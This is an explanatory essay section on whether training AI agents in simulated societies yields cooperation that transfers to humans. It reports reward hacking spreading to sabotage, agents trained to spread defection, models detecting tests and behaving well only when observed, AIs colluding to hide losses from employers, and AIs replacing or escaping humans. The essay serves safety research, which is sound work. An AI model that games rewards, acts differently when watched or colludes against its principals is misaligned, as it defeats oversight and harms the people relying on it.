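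### When bad conduct transfers

The methods that spread cooperation can also spread defection. Tennant and colleagues' selfish models remained selfish in new games. Hsing and colleagues also used their method to train seeds on messages that argued for defection. Adding one of these seeds to a Llama team cut cooperation from 62% to 13%.

Training on one kind of misconduct can also lead to others. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the designer intended, as the sorting program did when it returned an empty list. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to reward hack on coding tasks from real training environments and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable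 largely prevented the other misbehavior.

If the same is true of lying, a model might learn to lie in a game that permits it without becoming less honest elsewhere. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model on the same hidden-role game. One copy would be told that the rules allow lying and the other that they forbid it, but training would reward successful lies in both. The researcher would then compare how honest the two copies were in ordinary work.

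Studies of deception games have so far mostly measured how well deceptive skills carry over to new opponents, as in He and colleagues' work, or to new scenarios, as in Ying and colleagues' bidding game, which involved no training.

### How far the transfer reaches

The evidence for transfer is strongest between settings that share a dilemma. The Red-Black seed continued to argue for cooperation when the story changed, and its training also affected how agents traded in Sugarscape. Tennant and colleagues' results are weaker evidence because changing the labels was enough to disrupt the transfer. The mixed Sugarscape populations show that trained agents can also cooperate with partners they have not met. However, the Concordia agents had trouble enforcing norms, which suggests that such cooperation may not last among partners willing to exploit it.

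*Pedagogical Games* provides the most direct evidence that training on cooperation can improve conduct outside games, but its result depended on the choice of training game. An agent may also take fewer harmful actions without being trustworthy. With a small change to Sugarscape, researchers could test whether trained agents still deliver what they promised when they could secretly hand over spoiled spice that their partners would discover only much later.

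## Arguments over whether it would carry over to humans

The agents that traded so reliably in Sugarscape were dealing only with other programs. To get from there to an AI system that people can trust, supporters of training in simulated societies need an inference with four steps:

1. Agents in the simulation come to cooperate.
2. Training has given them a disposition to cooperate, so they do not work out each time whether it pays.
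3. The disposition covers humans as well as the agents they trained with.
4. It lasts after the agents have stopped needing humans.

Experiments support the first step, at least for some games and training methods. The debate over the other three rests mostly on argument. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole inference only about 41%. A developer who only wants agents to deal honestly with people for the next few years has an easier task, because the last step doesn't need to hold yet.

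### Is real concern cheaper than calculation?

An agent that cooperates only because it benefits will stop when it no longer benefits. The best reply is ozb's, that genuine concern for others takes less thought than constant scheming and is hard to fake. The main evidence comes from humans, and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares sets it out in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) before arguing against it. If caring less about others reliably led people to have more children, sociopaths would have replaced everyone else long ago. They have not, apparently because people notice when someone wants a deal with them but doesn't care about them. A commenter on another forum post, *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment*, adds that humans may have evolved some emotional reactions, such as crying, because they are hard to fake.

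Soares replies that concern for others is only one way to win allies. An agent can also build a long record of honesty, make its thinking easy for others to read, or merge with its allies completely. Some of these options suit software better than people, since a program could hand over its code but a person can't open their mind to a stranger. Agents that could do this in a simulated society would have less need for real concern for one another, so training might never produce it.

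The argument that a cooperative habit saves calculation also has a gap. Calculating in every encounter takes a lot of effort, but an agent could instead think the matter through once and decide whether to keep the habit at all. Suppose this review takes effort worth 100 points, and dropping the habit would gain the agent 0.02 points per encounter. The gains would equal the effort after 5,000 encounters, which a model that has a million conversations a day would reach in about seven minutes.

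An agent can also be untrustworthy without calculating anything. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) points out that reciprocity can rest on a learned habit, without any explicit weighing of gains and losses. But an agent might learn a habit of keeping all its promises, or of keeping only those made to people who might find out if it broke them, and it could follow either habit without calculation. In a simulation where every partner eventually finds out, both habits lead to the same behaviour and the same score. Even if training gives agents a disposition, the designer still has to find out which disposition it is.

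### What an agent might do with its own kindness

Soares also expects trouble once an AI starts to examine its own motives. Training may leave it with conflicting motives, which it may try to reconcile. For example, it might be kind when it thinks about particular people but recommend ruthless moves when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. It could then decide that the game theory is right and replace its kindness with other tools that do the same job. Or it might notice that it is kind only when a smiling human is in front of its camera, and resolve the inconsistency by dropping the kindness instead of extending it to everyone.

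He grants that each of these stories is implausible by itself, but claims that small differences in how a mind resolves its conflicts can greatly change what it ends up wanting. He gives the example of a person who enjoys sneering at a rival group but has a slight doubt about it, thinks it over and stops, even though the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt. An AI's kindness might likewise be strong throughout training and still give way to some faint consideration.

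One of the commenters on *Niceness is unnatural* answered that an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will avoid any change it can foresee would remove it, just as a parent would probably refuse a pill that ended their love for their children, however much money it would save them. The commenter conceded that the period before the agent approves of its own altruism is riskier, and that preserving a value through that period is probably not easy. Much then depends on how early the altruism becomes established. Ngo relied on a similar idea when he proposed starting obedience training before other motives had become fixed.

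Natural selection gave people desires that used to lead to children, and many people now satisfy those desires without having children. They use contraception, and a reader of *The curious case* notes that most men ignore the chance to father hundreds of children through sperm donation. This is encouraging for the proposals in one way, since a motive can evidently last after the rewards that produced it are gone. But the designer of a simulated society is in the position of natural selection, which rewarded reproduction and produced people who value other things. A designer who rewards cooperation might get agents that value something that merely accompanied cooperation in the simulation, such as the approval of other agents.

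Hendrycks suggests a safeguard that does not depend on the agent's motives. His "artificial conscience" is a separate module that assesses the actions an agent is considering and blocks the unacceptable ones. Unlike ozb's conscience, it does not direct the agent. It would have to be robust enough that the agent could not disable it. Making the agent report its plans honestly would also help, but the agent might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe. To show how easily people deceive themselves, Hendrycks cites a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

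### How humans came to be kind

Soares's remaining arguments concern the origins of human kindness. Any creature that partly adopts the goals of others has to settle many details, such as how much weight to give those goals, how long to stay patient and which kinds of cheating to watch for. How humans settled them depended on how their ancestors lived and how their brains work. Power corrupts people, for example, but a different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a different way, and nobody would know to guard against it.

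Soares thinks it plausible that people use the same mental machinery to model others as to model themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain is itself painful. Empathy may depend on this quirk of the brain, and an AI without it could receive the same rewards as a human child but learn something quite different.

A common reply to Soares is that researchers don't have to repeat human evolution. They can study how kindness works in people and build something similar, just as the Wright brothers studied birds without breeding new ones. The reply is reasonable, but it offers little support for using simulated societies, because it replaces them with research on human minds. One commenter, who was spending 80% of their time studying how human social instincts work, strongly agreed with Soares that a blind, evolution-like search among cooperating AIs is a bad way to produce kind ones.

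The philosopher Brian Skyrms has an explanation of kindness that a simulation could reproduce more easily. According to a reader of *The curious case*, his explanation is that strategies spread locally, so cooperators mostly meet other cooperators. People also tend to copy neighbours who do well, which has a similar effect within a lifetime.

Suppose half of a population playing the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates, the other half always defects, and each agent plays single rounds against strangers. If agents meet at random, cooperators average 1.5 points and defectors 3. If 80% of each agent's partners are of its own type, cooperators average 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points and defectors average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Cooperators score higher than defectors whenever more than 5/7 (about 71%) of each agent's partners are of its own type.

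A designer could arrange this by letting agents copy successful neighbours. But the reader who raised Skyrms's explanation doubted that it would extend to powerful AIs, because they would not have grown up alongside humans and would have little reason to expect humans to behave like AIs.

Human kindness is also an uncertain model, because people are much less kind to weaker creatures than to one another. In the same discussion, a critic pointed out that few people are vegan. Another participant replied that if one person in n is kind enough to trust with an AI's power, finding such a person takes log₂ n halvings of the candidate pool. One in 1,000 takes about ten halvings, and one in a billion, the most pessimistic figure anyone suggested, takes about 30. On this view, the human way of learning needs only a modest improvement to produce reliably kind minds.

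However, this calculation assumes that someone can measure kindness directly, which the participant admitted might be hard. It also starts from human minds. Language models may start fairly close to human minds because they learn from human text, but agents that learn only from one another would not.

Some people expect a more limited kindness. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* recounts a dispute between Soares and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI will plausibly be at least somewhat nice to humans, much as humans are somewhat nice to animals. The post treats the dispute as unresolved. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since humans run factory farms as well as nature reserves.

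### Which kinds of altruism would include people

Hendrycks examines the ways in which cooperation and altruism arise in nature and asks which of them would benefit humans. He thinks most would work much better among AIs than between AIs and people:

| Source of cooperation | Among AIs | Between AIs and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Returning favours | Likely, since AIs can benefit one another | Only while humans have enough to offer |
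| Reputation | Likely, for the same reason | Only while humans have enough to offer |
| Kinship | Strong, since AIs resemble one another | Too weak, since humans and AIs have so little in common |
| Competition between groups | Favours AIs that work together | Favours groups without humans, unless humans add value |
| Moral reasoning | May help | Helps only under several assumptions |

In his argument about kinship, he writes that kin selection requires the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness, but Hamilton's rule requires it to be smaller. His conclusion does not depend on this error, since almost no act of help meets the correct condition when relatedness is close to zero.

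Hendrycks says moral reasoning would protect people only if reasoning can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. He gives the example of an AI that reasons its way to utilitarianism, the view that agents should maximise total wellbeing. Such an AI might decide to replace humans with digital minds that need less space and energy. An agent trained to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, as in some of the moral-reward experiments, could reach the same conclusion.

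On reciprocity, Hendrycks compares humans to ravens, with which people rarely cooperate because ravens have little to give in return. A critic in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complained that Hendrycks drew extreme conclusions from verbal arguments when a formal model would have been useful. Simple arithmetic complicates the comparison. Suppose people give an AI something it would need ten hours to make, and it does an hour of work for them in return. If the AI becomes 20 times as fast at everything, making the thing would take it 30 minutes and the work for people would take 3. The exchange is still worthwhile for the AI, even though it is far better than people at everything.

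But dealing with slow humans also takes time, and that time may not shrink as the AI gets faster. If dealing with them takes ten minutes, the AI still saves 17 minutes by trading. Once the AI is 100 times as fast as it was at first, it can make the thing in 6 minutes, which is less than the ten minutes trading would take. So reciprocity could eventually end, as Hendrycks predicts, but superior ability alone would not end it. It could also end sooner if the AI could take what people have.

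### Breeding AIs or letting them compete

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) disputes Hendrycks's premise that selection will make AIs selfish, arguing that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Dogs evolved under fierce selection, but breeders chose the friendly ones. Humans likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, and customers generally want safe ones. He notes that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely.

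In *The Selfish Machine?*, the academic paper behind this essay, Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's argument. They agree that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry thinks they exaggerate how close ecosystem scenarios are. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

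Cannell's simulated society is a breeder scenario, because human judges score the agents and researchers choose which designs to develop. ozb's is closer to an ecosystem, because an agent's success depends on food and other agents' votes, although a human writes the rules. Boudry's reassurance therefore applies much better to Cannell's proposal than to ozb's.

Even a breeder can select only for visible traits, a point Boudry quotes from Darwin. Boudry also notes that dogs still sometimes bite after thousands of years of domestication. Ofria likewise selected by appearance when he deleted any organism that looked too fast, and his organisms evolved to look slow.

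The designer of a simulation could still answer Hendrycks's argument about groups. Hendrycks assumes that groups of AIs alone would outcompete groups that include humans, but the designer decides what counts as winning. Each group could include weak members that represent people, and the designer could select groups by how well those members fare. But after release, buyers and regulators would decide which systems spread, so for this answer to hold, they would also have to care how well people fare.

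### Partners who cannot punish

An agent trained among programs would face distribution shift when it dealt with humans, meaning that its new situations would differ from those it trained on. Humans think slowly, often can't tell what an AI has done, and may be unable to punish betrayal. Weis and colleagues' agents mostly defected against partners whose behaviour barely depended on how they were treated, and a powerless human could look like such a partner.

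The best reply is to include weak agents in the simulation and make even the strongest agents expect to meet a stronger one. In the thread under *Half-baked alignment idea*, ozb also suggested a form of reincarnation in which agents don't know how intelligent they will be in their next life. An agent would then have a selfish reason to want the weak treated well, since it might become one of them.

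This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people design a society without knowing their place in it. Hendrycks doubts that the veil would protect humans from AIs, because people who imagine themselves behind it rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow. Agents that are only reborn as other agents could overlook humans in the same way. One of ozb's critics asked how an AI would tell an intelligent agent from a rock, and what would happen once it was clever enough to think of people as ants.

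ozb proposed to give agents superficial traits at random, unconnected with their behaviour, so that they learn to judge others only by their choices. Agents could even experience discrimination themselves. This might teach them to overlook a human's unfamiliar appearance. A gap in intelligence is harder to overlook, because it affects what a partner can offer and whether it can retaliate.

The expectation of meeting someone stronger may not last outside the simulation either. Suppose cheating a weak partner gains an agent 5 points, and a stronger agent would punish it with a loss of 50. Honesty is worthwhile if the chance of punishment is above 10%. The designer can set this chance at 20% in the simulation, but the most capable AI in the real world might put it at 1%. ozb answers that the AI could still meet something smarter, such as an alien or an AI that it creates. The second is realistic,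 since developers keep replacing their models with better ones. But the successor would punish the AI only if it knew and cared how the AI had treated people.

The real world may also be harsher than the simulation. The same critic warned that agents from ozb's society, where food is plentiful, might behave differently where resources are scarce and cooperation brings little benefit. A designer could vary the food supply during training, but agents might then learn to cooperate when food is plentiful and fight when it is scarce.

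Hendrycks adds that some agents could become selfish only after release. As an agent with slight selfish tendencies gains power, selfish acts may help it reach its other goals, and further learning would then reinforce those acts. Tests before release could not detect selfishness that had not yet developed, so developers would have to keep testing agents after release.

### Telling the simulation from the world

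A capable agent might recognise the simulation and behave well only there. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which had software that reduced emissions during official tests. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's explanation of why punishment has never eliminated predatory behaviour among humans: people with predatory tendencies restrain themselves when others might catch them, so they escape punishment and pass the tendencies on.

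In 2023, Hendrycks called it conceivable that an AI would learn to detect tests. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that some of their models had written in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. A model that detects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but its good behaviour becomes harder to interpret. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about AI testing, and they would probably identify a village where agents vote on who eats as artificial.

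One response is to keep agents unsure whether they are in a simulation, though this deters small betrayals better than large ones. Suppose a betrayal would lose an agent 10 points in a simulation but gain it 1 point in the real world. The agent should behave if it thinks there is at least a 9% chance that it is in a simulation. If the real-world gain were 100 points, it should behave only if it thinks that chance is at least 91%.

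Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, doubts that models have a motive to deceive. Genes spread or disappear according to their effects, but a released model's future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry disagree and see deception already emerging from training. But Boudry's argument is about what happens after release. Before then, developers who judge models by appearances may still select for good acting, as Ofria's test did.

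A trustworthy agent could recognise every test and still be safe, because it would behave the same way when it wasn't being tested. But researchers can't confirm this from tests that the agent recognises. They would have to inspect its internal workings, or observe it in real work that it has no reason to think is a test.

### Loyal to whom?

If the training works and agents become truly loyal to one another, that loyalty could be bad for people. Hendrycks compares it to the behaviour of chimpanzees, which are often generous within their own troop and merciless towards others. He expects AIs to accept one another as members of their group more readily than they accept humans.

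Loyalty among AIs can also conflict with trustworthiness towards people. An AI bookkeeper might discover that another AI, which has kept many promises to it, has hidden a loss from their employer and wants it to keep quiet. The bookkeeper can be loyal to the employer only by reporting the loss, which would betray a partner that relied on it. An agent trained only among other AIs would have practised only loyalty to AIs. A designer would have to teach it which loyalty comes first, for instance by having agents work on behalf of weaker agents and rewarding those that refuse to conspire against the weaker ones.

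Hendrycks's own remedy also uses cooperation among AIs. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition that acts together against any member that tries to seize power. Boehm describes human groups doing the same to would-be tyrants, and ozb's society similarly relies on weak agents uniting against a strong one. The coalition works only if no agent is stronger than all the others combined. If four agents have strengths of 40, 25, 20 and 15, the other three can restrain the strongest, but not if its strength grows to 70 while theirs stay the same.

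Hendrycks acknowledges that the coalition itself might collude against people, but he thinks it plausible that many AIs with different goals would still be less risky than a single powerful one. To prevent collusion, he would keep the coalition dependent on humans, perhaps by designing AIs that can't function properly unless people are doing well. He compares this to the partnership between corals and the algae inside them. The algae give the coral up to 90% of the organic material they produce in exchange for shelter and nutrients. He expects selection to work against such dependence, because AIs without it would be more efficient, but thinks it could help in the short term.

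### Which objections also apply to study

Most of these arguments are objections only to training agents in simulated societies. If agents in a study turn out to be calculating, or to cheat partners too weak to punish them, researchers have learned something useful. Soares's arguments are even a reason to run such studies. One commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* thought experiments could now settle whether agents reliably develop kindness in suitable environments. Collusion is also worth studying, as long as the agents can't act together outside the simulation.

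Hendrycks's argument about selection counts against a study only if the agents could escape or someone might use them elsewhere. Boudry describes an extreme case from a book by Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory behind a huge wall and the winners get to reproduce, and calls it a very bad idea. A small simulation of simple agents carries much less risk, but researchers who evolve more capable ones would need to contain them and then delete them.

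Distribution shift is a problem when researchers predict how agents will treat people from how they treat one another. Researchers can partly avoid it by including human players, as the tests of Cicero did. Unequal power is harder to study, because a researcher can give an agent power over a weak program but can't safely give it the kind of power over people that worries Hendrycks.

Agents' ability to recognise a simulation is as serious a problem for studying them as for training them. Agents that know they are in an experiment may cooperate to look good, or lie only because they think they are playing a game. Researchers could run the same dilemma in several versions, from an obvious game to a realistic piece of work, and ask the agents afterwards whether they had suspected a test. If agents were less honest when they were less suspicious, their good behaviour in the obvious game would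 be weak evidence of how they treat people.
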